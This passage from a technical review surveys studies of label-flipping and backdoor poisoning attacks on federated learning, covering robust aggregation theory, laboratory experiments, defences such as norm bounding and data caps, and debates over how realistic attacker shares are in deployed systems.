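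$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{f\,\zeta^2}{n}+\frac{b\,\sigma^2}{m}\right),$$

where σ² is the variation among the gradients of one client's good examples. A tenth of the data going bad at a few clients is therefore worse than a tenth going bad at every client whenever clients differ from each other more than examples within a client do. To reach this error each client has to apply a trimmed mean to the gradients of its own examples before sending anything. A hospital that did so would probably trim some of its rare but correctly labelled cases as well.

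### Later results

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extend the argument for the mean to networks without a server, in which each client averages its model with its neighbours' models. On very uneven data, a robust rule's error grows with the square of the largest poisoned share in any honest client's neighbourhood, while the mean's error grows with the square of the poisoned share across the whole network. In one test network, a tenth of all clients are poisoned but at least one honest client has a third of its neighbourhood poisoned, so the squared shares are 0.01 for the mean and 0.11 for a robust rule.

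The experiments again used ten clients, one of them poisoned, and included a much larger network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes. On that network, the mean outperformed the robust rules when each client held ten classes of its own, but a robust rule did better when the data were evenly spread. The paper's result covers only poisoned labels, and the paper acknowledges that general data poisoning can disturb training without limit, so the result does not contradict the theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues.

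Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) replied directly to that theorem in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*. They accept that Byzantine clients and clients with poisoned data do equal harm to the training loss, but show that the two differ on unseen data. They use uniform stability, the most that replacing one honest training example can change the loss on any test example. Less stable training allows a larger gap between performance on training data and on new data.

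When *f* of *n* clients are bad, the server can use a robust rule called SMEA, which averages the *n* − *f* most mutually consistent updates. Under this rule and with convex losses, poisoned data add instability of order $f/(n-f)$, while Byzantine clients add at least order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ once they make up a third of the total. With 5 bad clients in 15, these expressions equal 0.5 and 1, and with 7 in 15 they equal about 0.9 and 2.6. The orders differ because a Byzantine client can adapt its updates to the others it sees, while a client with poisoned data must fix its dataset before training starts and can only send gradients of a smooth loss. Below a third, Boudou and colleagues have no proof that the two differ in order, though in their simulations with 15 clients the Byzantine attack did more damage at every number of bad clients from one to seven.

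Their analysis also shows a drawback of robust selection that plain averaging avoids. Suppose three clients send gradients of 0, −1 and 0.99, and SMEA averages the closest pair. That pair is 0 and 0.99, so the result is about 0.5. If one of the first client's ten training examples changes and its gradient becomes −0.1, the closest pair is now −0.1 and −1, and the result is −0.55. Changing one example has reversed the direction of training, whereas the plain mean would have moved by 0.03.

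For the Byzantine part of the problem, Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that could let a client show that it computed its update correctly from a dataset it had committed to, without revealing the data. A client that had labelled all its dogs "cat" would still pass, because the proof covers the computation and not whether the labels are right.

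## Laboratory experiments with deliberate label flipping

Researchers study label flipping by dividing a public dataset with known labels among simulated clients and changing the labels at some of them. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) set the pattern that most later experiments follow.

### Fifty clients with evenly spread data

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. Each dataset was divided at random among 50 clients, so every client held 1,000 CIFAR-10 or 1,200 Fashion-MNIST training images, with a similar mix of classes. In each of 200 rounds, the server drew five clients, each trained for one pass over its images, and the server averaged their models. A malicious client relabelled all its images of one class and otherwise trained normally. When 10% of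 clients were malicious and the chosen class was CIFAR-10's dogs, five clients relabelled about 100 dog images each, or about 500 of the 5,000 in the training data.

For each dataset they picked three pairs of source and target class, according to how often a model trained without an attack confused the two. That model misclassified 200 of the 1,000 test dogs as cats, but only 16 of the 1,000 airplanes as birds. The table gives the change in recall, in percentage points, mostly as an average over ten runs:

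| Source → target | Confusions without attack, per 1,000 | Source class, 10% malicious | Target class, 10% malicious | Source class, 30% malicious | Source class, 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → cat | 200 | −6.1 | +3.0 | −49.5 | −69.2 |
| Automobile → truck | 56 | −6.2 | +2.3 | −36.3 | −54.7 |
| Airplane → bird | 16 | −6.3 | +1.6 | −48.3 | −70.5 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 118 | −8.9 | +2.6 | −19.9 | −43.4 |
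| Coat → shirt | 51 | −10.0 | +2.4 | −28.7 | −58.9 |
| Trouser → dress | 18 | −2.2 | +0.3 | −40.3 | −42.0 |

At 10%, the attack changed the combined recall of the other eight classes by at most 0.34 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.20 points on Fashion-MNIST. The target class's recall rose slightly, because a model that predicts "dog" less often also misclassifies fewer cats as dogs. For the dog attack, the changes across all ten classes add up to a loss of only about 0.3 points in overall accuracy.

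Larger numbers of malicious clients did much more damage. Without an attack, the model recognised about 69% of the dogs. This recall was unchanged with 2% malicious clients, then fell to 66% at 4%, 61% at 10%, 44% at 20%, 20% at 30% and zero at 40%. The paper reports the loss at 10% as nearly 8 points in this series and 6 in the table. The abstract's description of substantial drops even with a small percentage of malicious participants is fair for some classes from about 4% upwards, but at 2% the recall of dogs, coats, trousers and shirts each changed by a point or less.

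At 40%, when the model no longer recognised a single dog, overall accuracy had fallen only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Losing the dogs should have lowered it by 6.9 points, since they are a tenth of the test set, so the model must have gained about 3 points, or roughly 300 test images, on the other nine classes. Most of these were probably cats that the clean model had misclassified as dogs.

How often a clean model confuses two classes was a poor predictor of the damage from label flipping. With 30% malicious clients, airplanes lost nearly as much recall as dogs, and shirts lost less than any other class. In theory, the most ambiguous pictures should be misclassified first, so dogs and shirts should have lost the most recall.

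The results also depart from the simple majority argument, under which clear pictures keep their correct class until more than half the labels are wrong. Trousers lost just over 2 points when 10% or 20% of clients were malicious, which fits the argument, but 40 points at 30%. This is partly because the server uses only five clients per round. When 15 of the 50 clients are malicious, they form a majority of those five in 15% of rounds, and when 20 are malicious, in 31%.

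Unlucky draws of clients cannot explain why dog recall averaged zero with 40% malicious clients, because honest clients were still the majority in more than two-thirds of rounds. A more likely cause is that a malicious client holds no images labelled "dog", so every training step on that client lowers the "dog" score for the image used. This extreme local drift gives the client more effect on the average than its weight suggests.

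### Who takes part in the last round

Tolpegin and colleagues also restricted the attack to part of the training. When malicious clients took part only before round 75, source-class recall dropped and then recovered quickly, although a few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds. The final model was about as good as one trained without an attack. When the attack started at round 75, recall fluctuated until the end of training, and in one CIFAR-10 experiment it finished about 10 points below the clean model's.

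Recall rose and fell with the number of malicious clients in each round. If a round included three or four more of them than the round before, recall could fall by 40 to 60 points, and it rose by similar amounts when three or four fewer took part. Final recall therefore depends heavily on which clients take part in the last round. When that round included at least one malicious client, final recall was on average 12.08 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24.46 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than when it included none. The gap ranged from 8.6 points for airplanes to 38.1 for coats.

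When 5 of 50 clients are malicious, about 42% of rounds include at least one of them. Multiplying 42% by the 12-point gap gives 5 points, close to the 6-point average loss on CIFAR-10. So that average may largely reflect a mix of rounds with almost no damage and rounds with about twice the average loss.

In a further test, malicious clients were available more often than honest ones, as could happen if most honest phones are in use during the day and cannot train. Each place in a round went to a malicious client with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. When at least 10% of the pool was malicious, source-class recall over the last 125 rounds could fall by more than 20 points. At a probability of 0.9, four or five of the five clients in a typical round are malicious, so far more than 10% of the data the model learns from comes from malicious clients.

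*Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning* (2021) reports that if clients train on only part of their data in the early rounds, no amount of later training makes up for it. Although the paper concerns missing examples rather than wrong labels, its result suggests that the quick recovery from early label flipping may not hold for every model and dataset.

### The share of relabelled images

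Tolpegin and colleagues spread the data evenly across clients, so their results cannot separate the effect of the number of attackers from that of the number of wrong labels. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) used an uneven split, which can separate the two, in an experiment for a summer school on federated learning. The data came from *Quick, Draw!*, a collection of sketches from an online drawing game.

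One experiment started with an image network pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned centrally on ten classes of sketches, which reached 97.5% test accuracy. Ten clients then continued the training for 50 rounds, all taking part in every round. They updated only the last layer, which contains 1.3% of the network's parameters. Each client held between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches, in different mixes of classes. Malicious clients relabelled every circle in their training data as a donut.

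The next table is in order of the relabelled share. The attack success rates come from 500 test circles:

| Malicious clients | Their weight in the average | Relabelled circles | Relabelled share | Attack success rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 31 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 296 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 888 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.5% |
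| 10 | 100% | 1,381 | 100% | 97.8% | 87.9% |

Label flipping by five clients, half of the total, had no effect, while flipping by three clients raised the attack's success rate to 12.6%. Perifanis and Pavlidis drew the malicious clients separately for each run, and only one client was in both groups. The other two clients in the group of three held at least 592 circles, or 43% of all the circles in training, so whether those two were malicious mattered more than how many others were.

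The relabelled share predicts the damage better than the number of attackers does because, as the theory describes, averaging the clients' models roughly minimises the loss on their pooled data. The five clients with few circles had half of the total weight, but most of it came from correctly labelled stars, clouds and other sketches. They held only about one in five of the circles.

The same paper also tested a backdoor on the same clients. The five malicious clients, whose ordinary label flipping had achieved nothing, put a small white mark on a fifth of their sketches and labelled those sketches "donut". The global model then classified 31.3% of marked test sketches as donuts. Marked sketches made up only a tenth of the training data, but no honest client held any, so all of them carried the wrong label.

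Relabelling the same share of a class can have very different effects in different experiments. With about a fifth of the source class relabelled, recall for dogs fell by 25 points in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiment, while recall for circles in the sketch experiment did not fall at all. Every client took part in every round of the sketch experiment, so no round could include an unusually high share of malicious clients by chance. The sketch model had also trained on 4,000 correctly labelled circles before the attack began, and without an attack it misclassified only 3 of 500 test circles as donuts.

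By the majority argument, the model should have classified most test circles as donuts when 64.3% of the training circles were relabelled, but it did so for only an eighth. That rate was still rising slowly, from 11.8% at round 40 to 12.6% at round 50. The small number of rounds is probably not the main reason, because the rate passed 80% within seven rounds when all ten clients were malicious. The clients' sketches may matter more. Perifanis and Pavlidis gave clients the examples that were hardest for the pretrained model, so the relabelled circles were often unusual, while the test circles were mostly typical. The clients also trained with Adam, which rescales each step according to the recent size of the gradients, so an honest client with few circles can move the weights for "circle" almost as far as a malicious client with many.

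These are five single runs with one random seed, and none of them has a relabelled share between 21.4% and 64.3%. They show that ranking attacks by the number of attackers can put them in the wrong order, but they give little evidence of the relabelled share at which the damage starts. About 80% of the test sketches had also been in the central training set, which may have made the model's predictions for the test circles harder to flip.

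### Different kinds of model

In *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack* (2024), Bhatnagar, Chattanathan and colleagues tested whether the type of model matters by training seven types on MNIST digits, divided at random among 10 or 100 clients. Four were neural networks or close relatives: logistic regression, a plain multilayer network, a convolutional network, and an LSTM, which processes its input as a sequence. The others were a support vector classifier and two methods that combine many decision trees, random forest and XGBoost. The server cannot average parameters for the tree methods, so it pools the clients' trees into one collection.

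They varied both the share of malicious clients and the share of labels each one flipped, from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, which gave 100 combinations for each model and pool size. Overall, 8% of labels are wrong whether 40% of clients flip 20% of their labels or 20% of clients flip 40%. Under the pooled argument, these two cases should cause equal damage on evenly spread data.

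Only the support vector classifier behaved that way over the whole range. Logistic regression performed worse when a few clients flipped many labels than when many clients flipped a few each. The multilayer network showed the opposite pattern, and so, less clearly, did the convolutional network. Local drift could explain the result for logistic regression, but not the one for the multilayer network. The models are also less comparable than they appear, because Bhatnagar and colleagues used either the 10-client or the 100-client results for each model, whichever gave the smoother curve.

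For some models, dividing the data among more clients lowered accuracy as much as an attack might. With no flipped labels, going from 10 to 100 clients reduced test accuracy from 84.3% to 70.9% for random forest, from 91.7% to 81.2% for XGBoost, and from 98.9% to 94.2% for the convolutional network. Logistic regression did not get worse.

A companion paper adds the element of time. Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025), in *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, made a quarter of 50 or 100 clients malicious during all ten rounds, the middle 30% of rounds or the last 30%. The malicious clients changed labels to the next digit up, with 9 becoming 0. The added eighth model is a simpler recurrent network. These are the resulting accuracies in percent:

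| Model | No attack | All rounds | Middle rounds | Last rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86.8 | 61.9 | 85.3 | 74.5 |
| Support vector classifier | 90.0 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 87.1 |
| Multilayer network | 94.6 | 92.4 | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| Convolutional network | 94.5 | 88.1 | 93.9 | 75.6 |
| Recurrent network | 92.0 | 91.6 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| LSTM | 97.2 | 96.6 | 97.1 | 96.6 |
| Random forest | 77.7 | 72.4 | 70.1 | 65.7 |
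| XGBoost | 85.3 | 79.8 | 84.4 | 74.0 |

When the attack came in the middle rounds, every model except random forest lost less than two points, consistent with the recovery that Tolpegin and colleagues saw. Random forest lost nearly eight points. Its final model contains the trees from every round, so trees from later clean rounds can outvote the bad trees but not replace them. However, XGBoost pools its trees in the same way and lost only one point.

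Attacks in the last three rounds did more harm, but the amount varied widely by model. The convolutional network lost 19 points and the LSTM less than one. Yet the convolutional network lost only 6 points when the attack ran through all ten rounds. An abrupt change late in training may do more harm than a steady one, or the difference may be chance, since the table has only one figure for each case. Logistic regression lost more under the full attack than under the late one, falling to 61.9% even though at most a quarter of the labels were wrong. The choice of model made more difference in this experiment than the timing did, and no theory yet predicts how the models rank.

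### Data from 55 real devices

Most of these experiments use digits or small photographs. Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack*, collected their own data from 55 Raspberry Pi single-board computers. Each device repeatedly timed a short computation, and the task was to identify from the timings which of four Raspberry Pi models the device was. Such a classifier could expose a counterfeit or a device posing as another.

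The experimenters grouped real devices into five simulated organisations, which served as the clients. The organisations had uneven mixes of device types, and some had only one type. Without an attack, the global model made 17 errors on about 550,000 test examples. In the attacks, one, two or three organisations changed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their labels to a different device type chosen at random.

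With plain averaging, accuracy stayed above 90% as long as the poisoned organisations flipped no more than half their labels. At 75% and above it collapsed, in some cases almost to zero. This is about where the majority argument for symmetric noise predicts the turning point. With four types, the correct label remains the most common one for each type in a poisoned organisation's data until 75% of its labels are wrong.

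Accuracy fell to between 20% and 40% even when only one organisation was poisoned at the higher rates. A count of pooled labels would predict this only if that organisation held most of the examples of several device types. Local drift may have contributed, because each organisation trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, on average, between averaging steps. This amount of local training makes the study more like a federation of companies than one of phones.

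Using real devices makes the inputs more realistic than images from a standard collection, but the wrong labels are no more realistic. The experimenters knew the type of every device and flipped the labels at random, whereas an organisation that really mislabelled its hardware would probably confuse particular, closely related device models.

### Image generators

A classifier can still learn the right class when correct labels outnumber wrong ones, but a model that generates images learns to reproduce the mislabelled examples too. Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, trained generative adversarial networks (GANs) to produce an image for a requested label. In a GAN, one network generates images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. If a sixth of the training images labelled "2" actually show a 3, a well-trained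 generator should produce a 3 for about one in six requests for a 2. Any share of flipped labels, however small, therefore does some damage.

The paper expresses this as a mixture. Let $P_s$ be the true distribution of source-class images and $P_t$ that of the target class. The generator learns

$$\tilde P_t=(1-\beta)P_t+\beta P_s,\qquad \beta=\frac{\alpha p r\,\Pi_s}{\Pi_t+\alpha p r\,\Pi_s},$$

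where α is the share of malicious clients, *p* is the share of their source-class images that they relabel, and $\Pi_s$ and $\Pi_t$ are the frequencies of the two classes. The factor *r* is the extra weight that a malicious client gives the relabelled images in its training, with *r* = 1 for plain label flipping. If ten of 50 clients relabel all their 3s as 2s and the digits are equally common, there are 20 false 2s for every 100 real ones, and β is 1/6. With *r* = 5 the false ones count as 100, and β is one half.

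The experiments used 50 clients and three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, and FEMNIST, which contains handwritten characters in 62 classes, divided by writer. To judge the generators, Shah and Ghosh used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common quality score that compares statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better. They calculated it for all generated images together and for the target class alone, in runs with *r* = 5:

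| Malicious clients | FEMNIST, all | FEMNIST, "2" | MNIST, all | MNIST, "8" | CIFAR-10, all | CIFAR-10, "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.4 | 31.7 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| 5 | 28.6 | 47.2 | 9.2 | 18.6 | 52.9 | 84.1 |
| 10 | 28.8 | 56.1 | 9.3 | 23.0 | 53.4 | 98.7 |
| 20 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 9.5 | 27.4 | 54.1 | 113.5 |
| 50 | 30.1 | 89.4 | 10.0 | 39.8 | 56.0 | 149.2 |

Even when every client was malicious, the overall score worsened by only 6% to 10%, while the score for the target class rose to between 2.6 and 3.9 times its clean value. The overall score does not depend on labels, so a convincing image of a 3 still counts as good when the model was asked for a 2. The change also affects only one class, out of 62 on FEMNIST. Overall accuracy can likewise hide damage to a single class in a classifier, but it does count a dog classified as a cat as an error.

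The paper also argues that the attack is inherently hard to detect. In its theory, for small β, the poisoned target class moves towards the source class in proportion to β, while its distance from the true target class grows only with β², which would be tiny at a β of 0.1. The paper's measurements do not fit this very well. On FEMNIST, with five malicious clients and plain flipping, β was 0.09. The measured distance from the true target class jumped from 0.4 to 39.9, while the distance from the source class rose slightly, from 221.0 to 222.9. The near-zero starting value may come from comparing the clean generator with itself, in which case any newly trained generator would look different.

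The table of FID scores is better evidence, but it supports the narrower conclusion that an overall score misses the damage. Scoring each class separately would have revealed the damage when five clients were malicious. Shah and Ghosh object that a defender does not know which of the many source–target pairs to watch. But scoring a target class does not require knowing the source, so FEMNIST would need 62 scores rather than thousands. The defender would need correctly labelled real images of each class for comparison, which may be hard to get in a federation.

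### Small pools, chosen attackers and clean labels

All these experiments have between 5 and 100 clients, so a single malicious client is at least 1% of the pool. None of them can test what happens if one phone in ten thousand has flipped labels. The strong effect of the last round also depends on drawing only five clients per round, and would be much weaker with a thousand.

The experimenters also choose how many clients are malicious. A fall in recall at 30% shows what would happen if 30% of clients flipped their labels, but it doesn't show how likely that is. Other papers examine whether such fractions are plausible in deployed systems. In the Raspberry Pi experiment, two or three malicious organisations out of five would require little collusion, but the same percentages of phones would mean a very large number of compromised devices.

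The honest clients in these experiments keep the labels of a curated dataset, which are nearly all correct. Real clients make mistakes, and some of those mistakes will be the same confusions that an attacker would choose. These add to the attacker's false labels, so the experiments may understate the total damage. They may also overstate the attacker's share of it, because their baseline is a model trained on correct labels. A working federation would have to compare its model with one trained on labels that include its clients' ordinary mistakes, which might already be several points worse on the class the attacker targets.

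## Attack simulations at the scale of deployed systems

Laboratory studies of label flipping often make 10% to 50% of clients malicious. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that such shares are implausible for large systems of phones. The attack papers they reviewed assumed that an attacker controls up to 25% of clients, and the defence papers assumed up to 50%. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need about 250 million phones to control 25% of its clients. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google.

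### What an attacker could afford

Buying 250 million cheap phones at the paper's estimate of $25 each would cost more than $6 billion. An attacker could instead rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or hide malicious code in a popular app. Either way, they would have to avoid Android's malware checks and keep up with changes to the training software. Anyone with that much access to people's phones could probably earn more from stolen passwords or bank fraud. An insider at the app's maker might compromise 10% or more of clients, but would probably control the server too, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

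Shejwalkar and colleagues set different limits for the two main kinds of attack. They consider model poisoning plausible on at most 0.01% of clients, because it requires breaking into the device. Corrupting a client's data is easier, so they allow up to 0.1%. For Gboard, these limits would still mean 100,000 and a million phones. The limits are expert judgements based on surveys and discussions among practitioners, including a Google workshop in 2020, and not counts of real attacks.

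### One client in a thousand

The experiments used three datasets: FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes. To get enough clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues divided the data of each of FEMNIST's 3,400 writers into ten parts. The table gives the accuracy under plain averaging, in percent, with 0.1% of clients poisoned:

| Dataset | Clients | Drawn per round | Poisoned clients | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
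|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 34 | 83.4 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1 | 86.6 | 85.1 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 5 | 85.4 | 85.3 |

The poisoned clients flipped all their labels, either by a fixed rule or to the class that was least likely according to a model the attacker had trained. The experimenters pooled these clients' examples and added noisy copies until each poisoned client had 20,000 examples to train on, or 50,000 for CIFAR-10. Honest clients averaged about 20 FEMNIST images or 50 CIFAR-10 images, so these attacks were much stronger than ordinary label flipping.

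The FEMNIST result is less certain than it looks in the table. The figures above come from the paper's introduction, but its results section reports a loss of about 5 points from 82.3% for the same share of poisoned clients. The paper calls both losses small. Yet it also argues that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a company because a competitor could benefit, and by that standard a loss of 5 points is serious.

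Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness to client sampling. With 34 poisoned clients among 34,000 and 50 drawn per round, about 95% of rounds contain no poisoned client. This cannot fully explain robustness in larger systems. If a server draws 5,000 clients per round and 0.1% of all clients are poisoned, more than 99% of rounds include at least one poisoned client, though almost all the clients in those rounds are still honest. In a test with 1% of clients compromised, the number drawn per round did not noticeably change the effect of data poisoning, which suggests that the small share of poisoned clients matters more than the number of rounds without any.

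The paper measures damage by comparing the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round with and without the attack. This measure does not reflect accuracy drops near the end of training, such as those Tolpegin and colleagues saw when malicious clients took part in the last round.

### Capping data and bounding updates

Capping the number of examples each client may use removes much of the advantage of the enlarged datasets. More mislabelled examples mean more training steps in the wrong direction, and so a larger update. With FedAvg's usual weighting by number of examples, they would also increase the client's share of the average. In a round with 49 other clients holding 20 examples each, a client with 20,000 would have 95% of the weight, but only 9% if the server capped every client at 100.

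Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it plausible for a poisoned client to hold a dataset up to 100 times the average size. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacks had negligible effects even at 1,000 times the average size, with both plain averaging and the robust rules, as long as no more than 1% of clients were poisoned. The cap on dataset size therefore didn't need to be tight, although the results for plain averaging varied between datasets.

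The server cannot see how much data a phone holds, so in practice the training program on the phone would have to apply the cap. An attacker who can only corrupt the data cannot bypass the cap, but one who has broken into the phone can.

*Norm bounding* limits the size of the update instead. The norm of an update *u* is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server chooses a limit τ and replaces each update by

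$$u\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|u\|}\right),$$

then averages the results. An update of (3, 4) has length 5, so a limit of 2 shortens it to (1.2, 1.6), which points in the same direction. In a plain average of *n* updates, no single client can then move the result by more than τ/*n*.

Norm bounding, which limits the size of each client's update, takes about as much computation as plain averaging. Multi-Krum, a robust aggregator that keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, makes about 12.5 million pairwise comparisons for 5,000 clients. With up to 1% of clients compromised, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that norm bounding, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean all kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point in most settings. In a much longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients sending manipulated updates, norm bounding lost nearly 5 points, while the other two rules lost none.

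These two defences stop one client that flips its labels from having the influence of hundreds, but they don't correct wrong labels. If such a client has an ordinary amount of data, it stays under the cap, and its update may also be within the norm limit. If 10% of clients flip their labels, their combined effect remains, and Shejwalkar and colleagues' attacks on norm bounding became effective at about that share.

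### Spam and malware detectors

In a later study, *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, Bi, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one model to recognise spam text messages and another to recognise malicious Android apps, and tested both with higher shares of poisoned clients. They simulated 200 phones, with 20 taking part in each round, and separately 20 organisations that all took part in every round. A deployed phone system has far more clients, and 200 phones are too few to test a poisoned share of 0.1%, which would be less than one phone.

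When the poisoned clients flipped all their labels, the models lost the following amounts of accuracy, in percentage points:

| Clients poisoned | Spam, phones | Spam, organisations | Malware, phones | Malware, organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | – | 0.02 | – |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 9.68 | 6.59 | 2.00 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 41.83 | 20.04 | 3.25 | 1.65 |
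| 40% | 98.58 | 50.20 | 8.01 | 3.64 |

Bi and colleagues regard attacks from up to 5% of phones as realistic, which is 50 times the limit set by Shejwalkar and colleagues, and the loss at that level was at most 0.14 points. They also doubt that an attacker could usually flip every label on a phone. A spammer might send messages that some owners mistake for genuine ones, but cannot stop those owners from labelling other messages correctly. They therefore ran a further test in which 40% of phones flipped only a quarter of their labels. The loss was 0.81 points on spam and 1.21 on malware.

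If the phones' data are similar, that test corrupts about 10% of all labels, the same as when 10% of phones flip all of theirs. Other pairs of runs also match in this way:

| Labels flipped overall | How the wrong labels were distributed | Spam loss | Malware loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All labels at 10% of phones | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| 10% | A quarter of labels at 40% of phones | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 20% | All labels at 20% of phones | 9.68 | 2.00 |
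| 20% | Half of labels at 40% of phones | 4.02 | 1.26 |
| 30% | All labels at 30% of phones | 41.83 | 3.25 |
| 30% | Three-quarters of labels at 40% of phones | 45.79 | 1.54 |

The total share of wrong labels predicts the order of magnitude in each pair, as the pooled argument would suggest. It doesn't explain why the spam detector failed so badly when about 60% of its training labels were right. With 40% of phones flipping all their labels, its accuracy fell from 98.58% to zero. A model that called every message spam would still score 50% on a balanced test, so this one apparently reversed nearly all its answers.

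The low losses at 5% may be partly due to easy data. About 70% of the non-spam "messages" were posts from Twitter, and the malicious apps dated from 2010 to 2012 while the harmless ones were from 2015 or later. A model could partly rely on the style of a tweet or the age of an app, which would leave fewer ambiguous examples that wrong labels could cause it to misclassify.

Robust aggregators helped considerably at the higher shares. With 30% of phones poisoned, Multi-Krum cut the spam model's loss from 41.8 points to 2.4.

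### Damage to a single class

Both papers tested attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. A FEMNIST model that stopped recognising an average character would lose only about 1.3 points of overall accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues chose untargeted attacks because these affect every user and can go unnoticed for a long time, since a company may never learn what accuracy it could have had. That choice is reasonable, but it leaves targeted label flipping untested at this scale.

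The conclusion of Shejwalkar and colleagues probably holds for common classes. Tolpegin and colleagues found no loss of recall for dogs when 2% of clients were malicious, twenty times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for data poisoning. Rare inputs are more vulnerable, because the attackers only have to outnumber the honest clients that have similar examples. If a phrase appears on 500 phones out of a million, then 1,000 poisoned phones, or 0.1%, could outweigh them.

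The appendix of *Back to the Drawing Board* cites an experiment in which a single client used model poisoning to make a model trained with plain averaging misclassify one chosen example every time. It also cites work showing that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite advanced defences. The paper's claim that production systems are "highly robust" therefore applies to their general accuracy, not to every prediction they make.

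### Fake clients

An attacker may be able to add fake clients instead of hacking real users' phones. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares the cost of the two approaches, assuming that a hijacked device costs $1 and that only one in a hundred has the target app and its data. An attacker who needs 100 real clients would then have to buy 10,000 hijacked devices for $10,000. Adding 112 fake clients to a pool of 1,000 real ones would cost $112 and make about 10% of the pool fake.

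The cheap attack, which used fake clients, was weaker but still did a lot of harm. On CIFAR-10 with norm bounding, 112 fake clients reduced accuracy to 52.5%, compared with 41.7% for 100 compromised clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues' model had reached 86.6% without an attack, with the data split somewhat more evenly among clients. A mixed attack, in which five compromised clients supplied data for 106 fake ones, cost $500 and reduced accuracy to 44.8%. All of these attacks manipulated the updates directly, so the figures don't apply to label flipping, which is generally weaker. They show that if a system accepts fake clients, the price of a hacked phone is a poor guide to the cost of an attack.

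Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that deployed apps do not let in millions of fake accounts. They argue that a company with this problem should fix its identity checks before it uses federated learning. Mozaffari and colleagues agree that apps such as Gboard and Siri have adequate protection, but they consider networks of cameras or routers and apps built on third-party code to be at risk.

The number of fake clients an attacker needs also depends on the size of the pool. To make up 10% of a pool with a billion real clients, an attacker would need 111 million fake ones, which would cost $111 million at a dollar each. For an app with 50,000 users, about 5,600 would be enough. An argument based on Gboard is therefore of little use for judging the risk to a small app with weak identity checks.

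### When one client is a hospital

Shejwalkar and colleagues also simulated 50 organisations, each with data from many customers or patients. Some of these people supplied poisoned data, up to 100 times as much as an average person. They were spread evenly over the organisations in some runs and concentrated in a few in others. Data poisoning had no effect in either case, even with plain averaging, because honest people greatly outnumbered the poisoners in the first case and honest organisations greatly outnumbered the affected ones in the second.

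In these simulations, the organisations were honest and only a small percentage of their users were dishonest. A hospital that mislabels its own scans is a different case, because a few clients in a small federation can hold most of the examples of a class, as in the sketch experiment of Perifanis and Pavlidis.

*Back to the Drawing Board* replies that banks and hospitals have contracts with each other and professionally maintained software, so an attack would require one of them to risk a lawsuit or a criminal charge. This is plausible for sabotage. The results of Bi and colleagues are also somewhat reassuring. One organisation out of 20 could flip all its labels with hardly any effect on either detector. With two, the average loss was still below one point, though it varied a good deal for spam. However, the datasets were large and similar, and the tasks were easy. A hospital that treats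 most of the patients with a rare disease would have much more influence over how the model diagnoses that disease.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly supported the criticism of laboratory assumptions but has not repeated the original test. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 clients with uneven data, slow devices and unreliable connections in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. The server drew ten clients at random each round, and between 1% and 10% of all clients were malicious. They averaged the attack's success over the last tenth of training so that the result would not depend on one unrepresentative final round.

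Backdoor attacks that had worked almost everywhere under ideal conditions became inconsistent. On two tabular datasets, several largely failed, and adding more malicious clients did not always help. On CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, some still succeeded at high rates. Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstate the risk but that backdoors remain a real threat. Their software includes label flipping, but the paper reports results only for backdoors, so it supports Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion only indirectly.

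The same paper also describes what 14 federated learning platforms offer. Only three list a robust aggregator among their security features, and most rely on simple averaging, so the behaviour of the plain mean matters in practice.

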